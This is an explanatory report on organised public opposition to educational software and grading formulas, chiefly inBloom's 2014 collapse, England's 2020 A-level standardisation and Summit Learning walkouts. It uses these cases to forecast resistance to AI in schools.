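# School revolts against data platforms and grading algorithms, and what they predict about public resistance to AI

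## The question, the terms and how the cases were chosen

Over the past fifteen years, schools have handed much of the work of using pupils' information to software. Programs store and combine pupils' records, pick the next exercise, monitor pupils during tests and in some cases work out their grades. Parents, students and teachers have several times organized against such a system and made a school or a government drop it. Those fights are a small but fairly well documented record of what happens when the public tries to refuse an algorithm, so they are a natural place to look when predicting how people will respond to AI elsewhere.

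Two of the fights ended surprisingly quickly. inBloom was a nonprofit that planned to store pupils' records for American states and pass them to teachers and learning apps. It had $100 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, and commitments from nine states. It launched publicly in February 2013 and announced its closure in April 2014, according to *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017). In England, the pandemic had cancelled the summer exams of 2020, so the authorities issued grades with the help of a statistical formula. Students received their A-level results, which decide university admission, on Thursday 13 August. Four days later, on Monday 17 August, the exams regulator, Ofqual, abandoned the formula, according to the government's guidance, *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020).

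Most school software has no such history. A press release in eSchool News, *Districts are more selective about edtech tools* (2025), gives figures from the software company Instructure: American districts used an average of 2,982 different digital tools in the 2024-25 school year, and students an average of 48 each. Instructure sells districts a product for tracking such tools, so it has some reason to count generously, but even a tenth as many tools per district would be a lot. AI also spread quickly in classrooms. In Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, 85 percent of teachers and 86 percent of students reported having used AI during that same year. There seems to be no count of how many of these products met organized opposition, but the share must be very small. The puzzle is why a few systems provoke opposition that defeats them while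 thousands of others, some of which collect much the same data, attract almost no attention.

### Terms

An *educational algorithm* is software or a formula that stores and combines pupils' data, directs their lessons, watches them or decides their marks. The term covers systems with and without AI, including Ofqual's 2020 formula and a chatbot that tutors children in algebra. Ofqual's formula performed *standardization*, which means adjusting teachers' grades so that results match an expected statistical distribution. inBloom was another kind of educational algorithm, a *student-data platform*, which gathers pupils' records from many sources and passes them to teachers or other software.

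A *grassroots revolt* is organized public opposition that starts with the people a system affects, rather than with a government, a party or a rival firm. One example is New York City's AI Moratorium Coalition, an alliance of groups of teachers, students and parents. A thousand separate angry emails to head teachers would not count, because nobody has organized them. The *trigger* is the event or feature that turns such private complaints into organized opposition. For England's students in 2020, results day is the obvious candidate. People other than those who started a revolt may finish it, as a legislature or a minister did in several cases.

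*Legitimacy* is people's acceptance that a body is entitled to make a decision in the way it does, even when the result goes against them. A student who fails an exam she sat is usually unhappy with the mark but still accepts that the exam board had the right to give it. In August 2020 that acceptance broke down. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, acknowledged that students had received results "for exams they never took" and that Ofqual's approach had "damaged public confidence", although it had been meant to protect public trust in qualifications. Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. A formula could predict exam grades better than teachers do and still lack legitimacy, and people happily accept some procedures that involve no judgement, such as tossing a coin to see who kicks off.

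A revolt counts as a *win* if the institution withdraws the system, suspends it or makes it optional while opposition is active. This is a low bar, and whether the win lasts is a separate question. In September 2026, for example, the Los Angeles school district declared a one-year *moratorium* on *generative AI*. A moratorium is a ban for a fixed period with a review due at the end, and generative AI produces text, images or speech in answer to a request, as a chatbot does. The moratorium already counts as a win, but earlier bans show why its durability should be judged separately. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City in January 2023, and that by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it. The definition also doesn't require that the opposition caused the change.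 A district that dropped a program for lack of money while parents were picketing its offices would still count, so each win also needs a check on why the institution acted.

A *veto point* is a person or body that can stop a system alone, such as a minister, mayor, legislature, school board or court. New York State's legislature was a veto point for inBloom. Education Week (2014) reported that a new state law had effectively ended the education department's relationship with the nonprofit. Associated Press' *Gates-funded student data group to shut down* (2014) described New York as inBloom's last active client, so by then one legislature's vote was enough to stop it. Illinois still allowed its districts to use inBloom, but none had.

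The *fallback* is the arrangement an institution can return to when it drops a system. Ofqual's fallback was the grades schools had already submitted, which were their estimates of what each student would most likely have achieved in each subject. After 17 August, each student received the higher of the school's grade and the formula's. Without the schools' grades, Ofqual would have had very little to replace the formula with that month, however angry the students were.

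### Why schools are an early test of consent

A pupil cannot delete the software used in a maths lesson as an adult can delete a shopping app, because the law requires children to be in education and the school chooses the tools. Families can sometimes opt out of one program or, with some difficulty, move to another school. Usually, though, refusing becomes a political matter, because it means persuading a school, district or ministry to change its decision for everybody.

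The people affected are also children, so parents have to judge harms that may show up only years later. Bulger and colleagues found that opponents of inBloom feared the data could damage children's future prospects or end up with advertisers. Such worries have continued since inBloom closed. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that nearly seven in ten parents in the 2025 PDK poll, a yearly survey of American attitudes to public education, opposed giving AI software access to students' grades and assessment data. Opposing something in a poll takes little effort, though, and many of those parents presumably have children who use such software every week.

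The officials who choose school software usually answer to voters, directly or indirectly. Most American school districts have elected boards. In New York City the mayor appoints the schools chancellor, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced the city's 2026 moratorium himself. In England the education secretary is a minister who answers to Parliament. In his *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Gavin Williamson (2020) apologised to young people and their parents the day after Ofqual's reversal. A minister who loses the public's confidence can lose the job much faster than a company might lose its customers.

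Parents also already know one another, and the sociologist Doug McAdam argues that such ties matter more than the size of the grievance. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, he argues that movements tend to grow inside existing groups because the members already think of themselves as a "we" and have some structure to act through. Building either from nothing is much harder. Schools already have parents' associations and teachers' unions. New York's coalition, for instance, includes a rank-and-file caucus of the city's teachers' union.

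These same features may make schools unusual. People can probably organize a revolt more easily against a school district than against a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring software, because the people those systems assess may never meet. A forecast that uses school revolts to predict resistance in those settings has to allow for this difference.

### Forecasting from past cases

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a three-step method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster identifies a *reference class* of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and then places the new case in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable. Flyvbjerg takes an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to a team that was writing a new high-school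 course in Israel. Its members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up, and that he could recall none of the others finishing in under seven years or taking more than ten. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

If the expert had remembered only the teams that finished, he would still have said seven to ten years, but he would have missed the large chance that the project would never finish. This is *selection bias*, the error that arises when people pick cases, or hear of them, because of how they turned out. Research on revolts is especially prone to it. A campaign that fizzled leaves a few local news stories at most, and a campaign that never began leaves none, so anyone who works from famous revolts will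 tend to think that revolts are common and usually succeed. A forecaster who wants to know how often an unpopular system will meet resistance also has to count the places where there was little or none.

To study environmental protest, McAdam and Hilary Boudet started from 20 American communities where someone had proposed a large energy project that carried official warnings of environmental risk, rather than from known movements, and counted the movements that arose. McAdam reports one. The 20 communities saw 28 protests, 24 of them in a single community, and in almost a third of the communities people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, the book from that research, concludes that the habit of studying successful struggles exaggerates how frequent movements are. The exact rate is less certain than that conclusion, because *To Act or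 Not to Act*, a similar study of 20 communities facing controversial energy proposals, found movements in 10. The difference probably comes from where each study drew the line between a movement and a handful of complaints, and any count of school revolts faces the same problem.

Nobody seems to have done the equivalent study for schools, which would start with every district that adopted a given program and record whether anyone organized against it.

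### The cases

The cases in the table come from a narrower search. A case qualified if people organized against the system, there is a record of what the institution then did, and primary documents exist, such as a law, an official statement or the institution's own guidance.

| System | Place | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| inBloom, a student-data platform | United States | February 2013 to April 2014 | States left; the nonprofit announced its closure |
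| Summit Learning, software that directs lessons | United States | 2017 to 2019 | Some schools dropped it or made it optional; others kept it |
| Standardization of school-leaving grades | Scotland | 4 to 11 August 2020 | The government restored the grades that the formula had lowered |
| Standardization of A-level and GCSE grades | England | 13 to 17 August 2020 | Ofqual dropped the formula; students kept the higher grade |
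| Grading formula of the International Baccalaureate, a diploma that schools teach worldwide | International | July to August 2020 | The organisation kept the formula but raised some grades |
| Standardization of Leaving Certificate grades | Ireland | September 2020 | The grades stood, with corrections for coding errors |
| AI textbooks | South Korea | 2023 to 2025 | The legislature removed their status as official textbooks |
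| Exam-monitoring and other school software | Several countries | Since 2020 | Most of it stayed in use |
| Generative AI for pupils | New York City | September 2026 | One-year moratorium up to 8th grade (about age 14) |
| Generative AI for pupils | Los Angeles | September 2026 | One-year moratorium for all pupils |

Two rows do not fully meet the first condition and are included for contrast. The Irish grades drew complaints and court cases, but no revolt on the English scale. The software in the eighth row is included because it survived, so it was also selected by outcome, in the opposite direction from the revolts. It can help show what a surviving system looks like, but we still lack a count of the districts where no revolt occurred.

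The rule favours large, well-publicised cases. A primary school that gives up a reading app after a bad parents' evening seldom publishes a statement, and hardly anyone outside the school hears about it, whereas regulators and state legislatures leave written records. The table therefore leans towards national systems, very big districts and places whose disputes reached the English-language press.

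The two newest rows are also provisional. New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to Klein (2026), in *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) explains that the moratorium allows supervised trials with some high-school students and that teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on student devices for an estimated 378,000 pupils. The decision surprised the district's school board, and reporters differ on its date. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, puts the announcement on Tuesday 1 September, while Mills Rodrigo puts it on the Wednesday, hours after New York's announcement. Both districts have a year from then to write a longer-term policy, so it is unclear whether either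 win will last.

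## inBloom: the shared student database that closed in 2014

inBloom, the oldest case in the table, made no decisions about pupils. It set no grades and chose no lessons, and American schools were storing records and passing them to other software long before it existed. Its defeat is therefore harder to explain than that of a formula that lowered students' marks.

### How it worked

In 2012 an American school district might keep some records on paper and others in several programs that could not exchange data. Douglas Levin, who ran an association of state education-technology directors, told Herold (2014), in *InBloom's Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges*, that each time a district adopted a new program, staff had to download pupils' details by hand, sort them in spreadsheets and upload them to the program's maker. He said this could take weeks and was not secure.

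inBloom offered to replace all that with a single link. A state or district chose which records to send and uploaded them to inBloom's store, which ran on Amazon's servers and arranged the data in a common format. Each client's records stayed in a separate, encrypted section. Companies that the client had approved could then reach the records through an application programming interface, a standard connection that lets one program request data from another. As Education Week (2013) explained, this spared small companies from building a costly new link to every database. Teachers would see the result as a dashboard, a screen that brought together a pupil's scores, attendance and other details and suggested suitable lessons.

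The service was free at first, but Kamisar (2014) reported in *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data* that the nonprofit planned to phase in a charge of $2 to $5 a pupil by 2015. At those prices New York, with 2.7 million pupils, would have paid $5.4 million to $13.5 million a year.

Sharren Bates, inBloom's chief product officer, told Kamisar that clients decided which people and apps could see the data, and that inBloom's own staff could look only when a client asked for technical help. But the client was sometimes the state rather than the district. When the superintendent of Pearl River, a New York district with 2,700 pupils, asked inBloom to delete the district's records, inBloom refused because its agreement was with the state. The format could hold about 400 items per child, including disciplinary and health records. New York said it was sending only some of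 these, but parents could not verify that.

The nine states inBloom listed as partners had more than 11 million pupils in total. That figure includes everyone enrolled in those states, but most of the states had promised far less. The table draws on Kamisar and on Davis and Molnar (2014), in *New York Seeks an Alternative to inBloom*.

| State | What it planned | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Records of nearly all public-school pupils | Legislature barred the arrangement, March 2014 |
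| Louisiana | State records, used to check course applications | Superintendent removed the data, April 2013 |
| Colorado | Pilot in Jefferson County (86,000 pupils) | School board ended it, November 2013 |
| Illinois | A few pilot districts, then about 35 more | State made it optional; Chicago declined, November 2013 |
| Massachusetts | Pilot in Everett (6,700 pupils) | Pilot finished; the state had no plans to continue |
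| North Carolina | Pilot in Guilford County (74,000 pupils) | District withdrew, August 2013 |
| Delaware, Georgia, Kentucky | Observers with no firm plans | Said in May 2013 that they would not share data |

Three of the nine, in other words, had nothing to withdraw from.

### From a blog post to a state law

The Gates Foundation announced the project on 3 August 2011, under the name Shared Learning Collaborative, and likened it to an app store for teachers. Leonie Haimson, who ran Class Size Matters, a New York group campaigning for smaller classes, responded the same day in NYC Public School Parents' *Unholy alliance between Murdoch, Klein and Bill Gates* (2011), and again on 9 August in the Huffington Post. She warned that such data systems had great potential for abuse, but at this stage she wrote mostly about money and influence rather than privacy. Wireless Generation, which was to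 build the software, belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, then in a scandal over phone hacking at its British newspapers. Wireless Generation had also helped to build ARIS, an $80 million data system for New York City's schools, which Haimson called a total failure at helping teachers share lessons. The city comptroller's audit the following January, which Bulger and colleagues quote, found that many teachers and principals were not using ARIS as the city had intended.

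Her side had its first success within weeks, when the state comptroller refused to approve a $27 million contract between New York's education department and Wireless Generation, citing the investigations into News Corporation. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, which Haimson and other opponents founded in 2014, records the episode in its partisan but carefully dated *inBloom Timeline*. The success was short-lived, because in December the state's education board approved sharing pupils' data with the Gates-funded collaborative, which had hired the same firm.

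Consent became the main issue in the autumn of 2012. Haimson's group asked the state to get parents' permission before sharing any child's records. A lawyer for the education department replied that parents had no right to be asked, because the purpose of the sharing was to improve instruction. In January 2013 the group published a fact sheet for parents in all nine partner states. Diane Ravitch, an education historian and prominent critic of test-based reform, reprinted it on her blog. Within days, activists in Louisiana read it there and filed a public-records request. inBloom had publicized its list of partners to show momentum, but the list also helped opponents find allies.

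The database drew national attention in March, when eSchool News (2013) carried a Reuters report that the $100 million system already held files on millions of children, some with Social Security numbers. That week, inBloom celebrated its launch at an education conference in Texas with parties, rock bands and a speech by Bill Gates.

Louisiana left first. Its superintendent, John White, had been using inBloom to check the names, sexes and birth dates on applications for outside courses. Ujifusa (2013), in *Louisiana Ends Data-Storage Arrangement with inBloom*, reported that White reversed himself a day after telling the state board again that he supported inBloom. His letter to the board referred to "compelling testimony" at that week's meeting (NYC Public School Parents, *John White's letter to his Board of Education*, 2013).

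Ten days later, on 29 April, about 150 people came to a town hall in Brooklyn. Woyke (2013), in *NYC Parents Raise Questions About InBloom*, reported that Haimson had invited inBloom and the Gates Foundation and that both had declined. Two state officials came only to observe and would not take questions, so Adina Lopatin, a deputy chief academic officer for the city's schools, answered them. She told the audience that nobody would own or sell the data, confirmed that parents could not opt out, and disclosed that New York had already sent pupils' data to inBloom. Many in the room had thought the state was still preparing to send it. According to Frost (2013), in *Parents outraged over NYC schools data sharing program*, the crowd laughed when Lopatin explained that companies would need a contract to see the records.

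It remained unclear what data New York had sent to inBloom. In September a state official testified under oath that the department had not yet uploaded any personally identifiable data. In November EdSurge (2013) reported that inBloom already held data on 90 percent of the state's public and charter school students. Both accounts could be true if the upload left out names, but parents had no way to check.

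Jefferson County, near Denver, prepared for inBloom better than any other partner. Its staff made explanatory videos, trained teachers and held public sessions, and in September 2013 the superintendent, Cindy Stevenson, let parents opt out, which New York was refusing to allow. Opposition continued, and Rachael Stickland, a mother who had first addressed the school board in March, was by then the most visible member of a group of parents opposed to inBloom. *What election day meant for data and privacy in schools* (Noonan, 2013), an account by an outgoing board member, describes how criticism grew when the district would not disclose which data it planned to send, and how the argument widened to testing, teacher assessment and the power of foundations. On 5 November three conservative candidates won the open seats on the five-member board, and two days later the board dropped inBloom.

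The election that Noonan treats as the parents' verdict on inBloom also involved party politics and a tax vote. Chalkbeat's *Jeffco superintendent announces retirement* (2013) reported that the county Republican Party had endorsed all three winners, and that one former board member thought their opposition to a $950 million state tax rise for education had helped them. About 65 percent of the county's voters rejected the tax. The Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank, expected the winners to take their seats on 21 November, so the outgoing board made the decision on inBloom after seeing the election result. Stevenson told Kamisar that the critics had never been a majority of parents.

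That left New York as the only state with full plans for the system. Around 40 districts there gave up federal grant money rather than use dashboards that drew on inBloom. Nearly 50 members of the state Assembly asked the education department to stop, and Bill de Blasio promised to end the data sharing during his winning campaign for mayor. Twelve New York City parents sued, but a judge dismissed their case in February 2014. In the state budget of 31 March, the legislature barred the education department from giving identifiable pupil data to a "shared learning infrastructure service provider", the term used in the statute on the New York State Senate website. The Baldwin Teachers Association, a local union, told its members that the term meant any company that stores or organizes pupils' data to supply a dashboard operator.

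The clause described inBloom's business almost exactly. The department told inBloom to delete the data it held, and on 21 April inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, announced the closure. In a letter printed in *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns* (Herold, 2014), he blamed misunderstandings and "misdirected criticism" and admitted that winning public acceptance would take more time and money than anyone had expected.

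Opposition clearly caused the exits in Louisiana and New York, and probably the one in Colorado. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Chicago's school system told Kamisar that it left because it could manage its own data, although parents' groups and the teachers' union had held a forum on inBloom shortly before. Guilford County gave no reason. inBloom also had commercial trouble. The companies that already held districts' records did not want a nonprofit to come between them and their customers, and one technical expert told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom was already losing to them before the protests ended it. James Peterson, the technology chief of an Illinois pilot district, urged inBloom to let clients run the software on their own servers. Its staff answered that they did not want 50 copies of inBloom around the country, and Peterson recalled thinking, "you're probably not going to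 have one." inBloom might have failed without the protests, though surely not within fourteen months of its launch.

### Specific harms and vague benefits

The fullest attempt to explain the collapse is a study by Bulger and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society. Between October 2015 and December 2016, they interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each and asked them to suggest others to interview. The interviewees included state and district officials, former Gates and inBloom staff, engineers, software executives, privacy specialists and parents.

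Their explanation is that opponents could describe a specific harm to a particular child, while inBloom could not describe a specific benefit. A mother could easily imagine her son's suspension or diagnosis leaking and following him into adulthood. The replies she heard were about encryption, compliance with federal law and the general promise of personalized learning. Nobody could tell her what her son would gain, so even a small risk seemed not worth taking. Tom Dunn, the communications director of New York's education department, told the researchers that he kept asking in meetings what the system did and what he could tell a teacher or a parent, but never got enough to work with. Bill Fitzgerald, a former teacher who wrote often about inBloom, made the same complaint on the day it closed, in an interview for Madda's (2014) *What inBloom's Shutdown Means for the Industry*. He said inBloom's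 staff had promised that data would transform education but had no concrete examples.

Jefferson County did explain itself and still lost. Its technology chief, Greg Mortimer, told the researchers that he too had struggled because he had no real cases to show parents. This suggests that better communication could not have solved the problem. inBloom had not yet helped any child, and the closest precedent was ARIS, which New York's teachers had largely ignored. Haimson made the same argument in Brooklyn, describing the benefits as hypothetical in a slide heading.

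Most of the study's limits come from its choice of interviewees. Haimson is the only organizer of the opposition among the 18 listed. Most of the others had built, bought or promoted inBloom or similar systems, so they were likely to think that a good product had been badly explained. In *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data* (Herold, 2017), Haimson said the researchers had assumed inBloom was revolutionary and safer than existing systems, and so had found the parents irrational. She also resented their quoting people who compared her side to the anti-vaccination movement. Monica Bulger replied that failing to understand something was no reason to forbid it, and that it was fair to ask whether the fears were accurate. The study discloses that Data & Society had received money from Microsoft and, earlier, from the Gates Foundation, and that one researcher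 had worked for a contractor on New York's data portal. It also states that no funder took part in the research.

### Security and consent

inBloom's defenders had a good case on security. Bates pointed out to Education Week that districts had for decades kept the same records in unlocked filing cabinets or emailed them around in spreadsheets. Robert Moore, a consultant who had helped to write a privacy guide for schools, praised inBloom's protections, and Mortimer said that an independent review had confirmed them. Some of the accusations were also false. inBloom was not selling pupils' data, and THE Journal's *inBloom to 'Wind Down'* (2014) quoted its written policy against doing so. It was not building a national database either, since each state's records stayed apart. Stevenson complained to Kamisar of a "mythology" that had nothing to do with her district's plans.

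Opponents repeatedly quoted inBloom's own privacy policy, which warned that it "cannot guarantee the security of the information stored". The warning alone proves little, because no honest database operator could promise perfect security, and inBloom's spokesman told Kamisar that it would be liable to its clients for a breach caused by its own failures. But those clients were states and districts, and parents had no contract with anyone. Haimson also argued that gathering so many records in one place would make them a better target for hackers. Keeping each record more securely does not answer that concern, because a successful thief would still get records from many schools rather than one.

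Defenders also had little answer to objections about consent. A federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, restricts how schools disclose pupils' records, but the US education department had loosened the rules under it, and New York's officials relied on exceptions that let them share data with contractors without asking parents. EPIC's *Amid Privacy Backlash, Student Data Firm Dissolves* (2014) recounts that the privacy group had sued over those changes in 2012. When parents asked to keep their children out, a New York spokesman replied, according to Haimson in WNYC's *NYC Parent Sounds Alarm on Student Privacy* (2013), that "when parents register a child for school they give up" the right to keep the information private. Whatever its legal merits, this was a disastrous thing to tell parents. Without an opt-out, parents who might have been satisfied with withdrawing their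 own children had to stop the whole system. Jefferson County's opt-out did not calm people down, but the county offered it only after six months of argument.

### Snowden, Target and Common Core

inBloom also had bad luck with its timing, though the dates rule out part of the usual story. Bulger and colleagues connect the backlash with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and with the theft of customers' data from the retailer Target. Snowden's first revelations appeared in June 2013. By then Louisiana had left, Delaware, Georgia and Kentucky had disowned the project, and a New York bill to require parental consent had 59 sponsors in the 150-seat Assembly. Target disclosed its breach that December, after Jefferson County and Chicago had gone and days after the Assembly members had sent their letter. Such news may have hardened opinion in New York during the last few months.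 It cannot have started the revolt.

Opponents had already cited earlier scandals. In May 2013, Class Size Matters (2013) wrote to New York's education board about a breach at the discount website LivingSocial, the phone hacking at News Corporation and Bloomberg journalists' monitoring of clients' financial terminals. Of these outside events, only the phone hacking clearly changed a decision, when the comptroller rejected the 2011 contract.

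Anger at school reform probably mattered more. In 2010, states began adopting the Common Core, a set of shared standards for English and mathematics, and over 40 eventually did so. New York, with help from a federal grant of nearly $700 million, tied the standards to new tests, a new system for evaluating teachers and the data dashboards. Mary Fox Alter, superintendent of the Pleasantville district, told Bulger and colleagues that the dashboards were one of four parts of this package and that the other three were "fatally flawed". Anyone who disliked the tests or the evaluations therefore had a reason to oppose inBloom, and similar anger soon contributed to a mass boycott of the state's exams. The state's decision to leave inBloom also grew out of the dispute over school reform. On 10 March 2014, a panel that Governor Andrew Cuomo had appointed to review the Common Core recommended ending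 the relationship with inBloom, and the legislature did so three weeks later.

The Common Core also helps to explain why left and right both opposed inBloom. In April 2013 the Republican National Committee passed a resolution against the standards that also raised the privacy of pupils' data. Graham County Tea Party Patriots' *Absolutely Outrageous* (2013) described inBloom as a national database of schoolchildren and its funder as "pro-internationalist". Haimson's allies in New York, including the city's teachers' union, objected mainly to private companies profiting from public schools. Because states had joined inBloom and Gates had paid for it, it aroused both conservatives' fear of a distant government and progressives' fear of corporations.

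The alliance was loose. In Jefferson County, Mortimer recalled, the Tea Party used inBloom as a weapon in its campaign for the school board, while teachers' union officers spoke in favor of the project. New York's teachers' union was lobbying to end it. The two camps could agree to remove inBloom without agreeing on a replacement, which was enough for a legislature that wanted to act.

### What changed for pupils' data

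Bulger and colleagues count more than 400 student privacy bills introduced in state legislatures from 2013 onwards, some of which passed. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Louisiana, which had once promoted inBloom, barred its schools from collecting certain data without parents' permission and ordered new student ID numbers to replace Social Security numbers. New York now requires its education department to have a privacy officer. The industry responded with the Student Data Privacy Pledge, a voluntary promise of responsible practice that had 323 signatories by January 2017. Natasha Singer of the New York Times criticized the pledge for having no means of enforcement and found security lapses among its signatories.

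The software market went on much as before. Schools still needed to move records between programs, and companies took over parts of that work with closed products that districts adopted one at a time. Herold's first article on the aftermath names several. Clever, a start-up whose chief executive insisted that it was "literally nothing like inBloom", passed class lists between about 20,000 schools and 100 software makers without storing them. eScholar, which had been working with inBloom on New York's dashboards, ran a central data warehouse for each of more than 3,600 districts. PowerSchool, then a Pearson product, held information on roughly 13 million children, and much later had a very large data breach. Levin found it ironic that parents had fought inBloom, a nonprofit with public code, and had probably helped more profit-making companies enter the market. Haimson answered that parents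 wanted to limit access to their children's data, whoever was providing that access, and that inBloom was only the first fight. She was still organizing in 2026, in the campaign against AI in New York's schools.

Fitzgerald was blunter in FunnyMonkey's *New York Pulls Out Of inBloom. Ho Hum*. He pointed out that New York still collected the same items about each child and kept them in a statewide store, and that districts could still give records to the vendors of their choice. He called the outcome "a change in software procurement" more than a victory for privacy. That is a little harsh, because the revolt stopped New York from handing millions of identifiable records to a central supplier and forced officials to plan for privacy. But the law that ended the project restricted only one kind of middleman working for one state department, and did not limit data collection. Bulger and colleagues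 leave open whether pupils' data is safer without inBloom, and nobody seems to have measured it.

The clearest gain for parents is that they can now find out more about who holds their children's data. The New York City Department of Education publishes a list of companies that hold its pupils' personal information, with a statement from each about storage and security. In the entry for 21stCentEd, for example, parents can read that the data may be stored in a cloud run by a subcontractor. The crowd in Brooklyn had objected to much the same kind of storage, but in 2013 they had to hold a public meeting to learn about it.

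## Summit Learning: walkouts and withdrawals in American schools, 2017 to 2019

Pupils used the Summit Learning website in class, in some schools for hours a day, so they could say for themselves what they disliked about it. They had never logged in to inBloom. Pupils in Brooklyn and Kansas walked out of lessons over Summit. Its backers were as rich as inBloom's, and Leonie Haimson criticized both, but Summit lost schools one at a time rather than collapsing as inBloom had.

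### What schools signed up to

Summit Public Schools, a network of publicly funded, independently run charter schools in California and Washington State, designed the program for its own pupils. In 2014 Priscilla Chan toured one of the schools and urged her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, to visit. Zuckerberg assigned five Facebook engineers to develop the software, and from 2015 Summit offered it free to other schools. The couple's philanthropic company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), later took over the engineering, and by April 2019 it had also committed $99.1 million in grants (Bowles, 2019, *Silicon Valley Came to Kansas Schools. That Started a Rebellion*).

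In each subject, pupils worked at their own pace through a "playlist" of readings, videos and web links, then took a multiple-choice test when they felt ready. They needed eight correct answers out of ten to pass and could try again, though the software alerted the teacher after several failures in a row. A line on the screen showed their progress. Group projects were supposed to fill most of the remaining time, and every pupil was supposed to meet alone with a mentor teacher for at least ten minutes a week. The software was simpler than its reputation suggested. According to the news site eLearningInside, it used no adaptive algorithms; teachers set each pupil's path and the program tracked it.

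Summit held pupils' names, email addresses and test results, and passed information to 18 or 19 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Haimson told Bowles that Summit also planned to track pupils through college and beyond. Summit's contracts barred it from selling the data. Elana Zeide, a privacy scholar who examined the agreements for Tabor, judged them about as strong as anyone could hope for (*Mark Zuckerberg Is Trying to Transform Education. This Town Fought Back*, New York Magazine, reposted by PhD Advice Hub, 2019).

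Schools got the software for free but usually had to buy the laptops. The larger burden was on teachers' time. Schools sent staff to summer training, rebuilt lessons around the playlists and promised weekly mentoring. Mentoring 25 pupils would take a teacher more than four hours a week, and missed or hurried sessions became one of the most common complaints.

### Cheshire, Connecticut

People move to the suburb of Cheshire for its schools. In autumn 2017 its district introduced Summit to about 540 of its roughly 4,000 pupils, in five schools, after staff visited Massachusetts and admired the program there. Associated Press' *School ditches online learning program after parents revolt* quoted a mother, Heidi Wildstein, asking what had been broken in a successful system "that they needed to experiment with our children."

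Pupils found they could skip the lessons and pass the tests by guessing or by keeping the answers open in a second browser tab. One eighth-grader told Tabor that she saw her mentor about once a month, for a few minutes, because the teacher was busy with struggling classmates. Wildstein's son was distraught when faulty software made some questions impossible to answer correctly. Other children loved the program, and one mother said it suited her perfectionist daughter very well.

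Some parents asked to move their children to classes that did not use Summit. Administrators refused because transfers would upset the balance of class sizes. The parents then organized on Facebook and Slack and lobbied the town council and state legislators. In November they began a petition called "Press Pause on Summit", which drew more than 450 signatures. The petition asked only for a suspension while the district reviewed the content in detail (Nazerian, 2017, *Connecticut School District Suspends Use of Summit Learning Platform*). It also raised other concerns, including whether the schools had enough staff for the mentoring and whether sharing the data was legal (Schwartz, 2017, *Two Districts Roll Back Summit Personalized Learning Program*).

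In December a father, Mike Ulicki, was looking through the next term's social-studies links when he found a photograph of an ancient statue of a man having sex with a goose. He posted it on Facebook, and a school board member said he would call for a vote on the program. Before any vote, the superintendent, Jeff Solan, suspended Summit in a letter of 18 December, citing problems with its content and "misinformation within the community". Solan told Nazerian that he was not giving in to parents, but told the Associated Press that officials had not meant to suspend the program until they learned of that page. Parents had found the page by combing through the lessons, so their campaign seems to have contributed to the decision. Within half an hour of sending the letter, Solan was hearing from families who were angry to lose Summit.

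In August 2018, eLearningInside's *Opposition to Summit Learning in Cheshire, CT Forms Personalized Learning Task Force* reported that the program would not return. Solan told Tabor that if he could start again, he would explain the change at greater length and ask for volunteers.

Indiana, a town in Pennsylvania, tried something close to that. In the same week as Solan's letter, its school board cut the program from four subjects to two and let parents of sixth-graders choose whether their children took part the following year. In a survey by the local university, 70 percent of students had wanted Summit "dropped or made optional", so it is unclear how many wanted it dropped. The board ended the program in April 2019. The superintendent said that interest had declined, the district could not staff the program, and other classes were growing. Making Summit optional had met the parents' immediate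 demand, but it left a small program that was harder to justify.

### Brooklyn

Pupils at the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn organized their own protest, and nearly 100 of them walked out on 5 November 2018, according to *Brooklyn Students Protest Use of Online Learning Platform Designed by Summit Learning* (Genota, 2018). They said that they spent hours a day looking at a screen and had to teach themselves. New York parents made much the same complaint about screens when they objected to chatbots in 2026.

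Summit's leaders blamed the school, saying it had started every grade at once and left some teachers untrained, according to Ed Notes Online's *Brooklyn Students Are Protesting Silicon Valley's Favorite Education Program* (2018). That may well be true, but it would not have helped the pupils in those classes, and Summit had let the school go ahead.

Within a week, the city's education department restricted the use of Summit at the school, according to a New York Post story that Ed Notes Online passed on. The students also wrote to Zuckerberg, Tate Sullivan (2018) reported on 15 November in *'Dear Mr. Zuckerberg'*. "We refuse to allow ourselves to be experimented on in this way," they told him.

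### McPherson and Wellington, Kansas

Kansas had announced support for educational "moon shots", and in 2017 it picked McPherson, a town of 13,000 people, and Wellington, a town of 8,000, among the districts to attempt them. District leaders in both towns chose Summit and introduced it in autumn 2018. Many parents were delighted at first. Then children came home with headaches, hand cramps and anxiety, and some said that their mentoring sessions lasted two minutes or never happened. One history playlist linked to a Daily Mail article surrounded by pictures of women in bikinis, a link that Tavenner later conceded was a bad choice.

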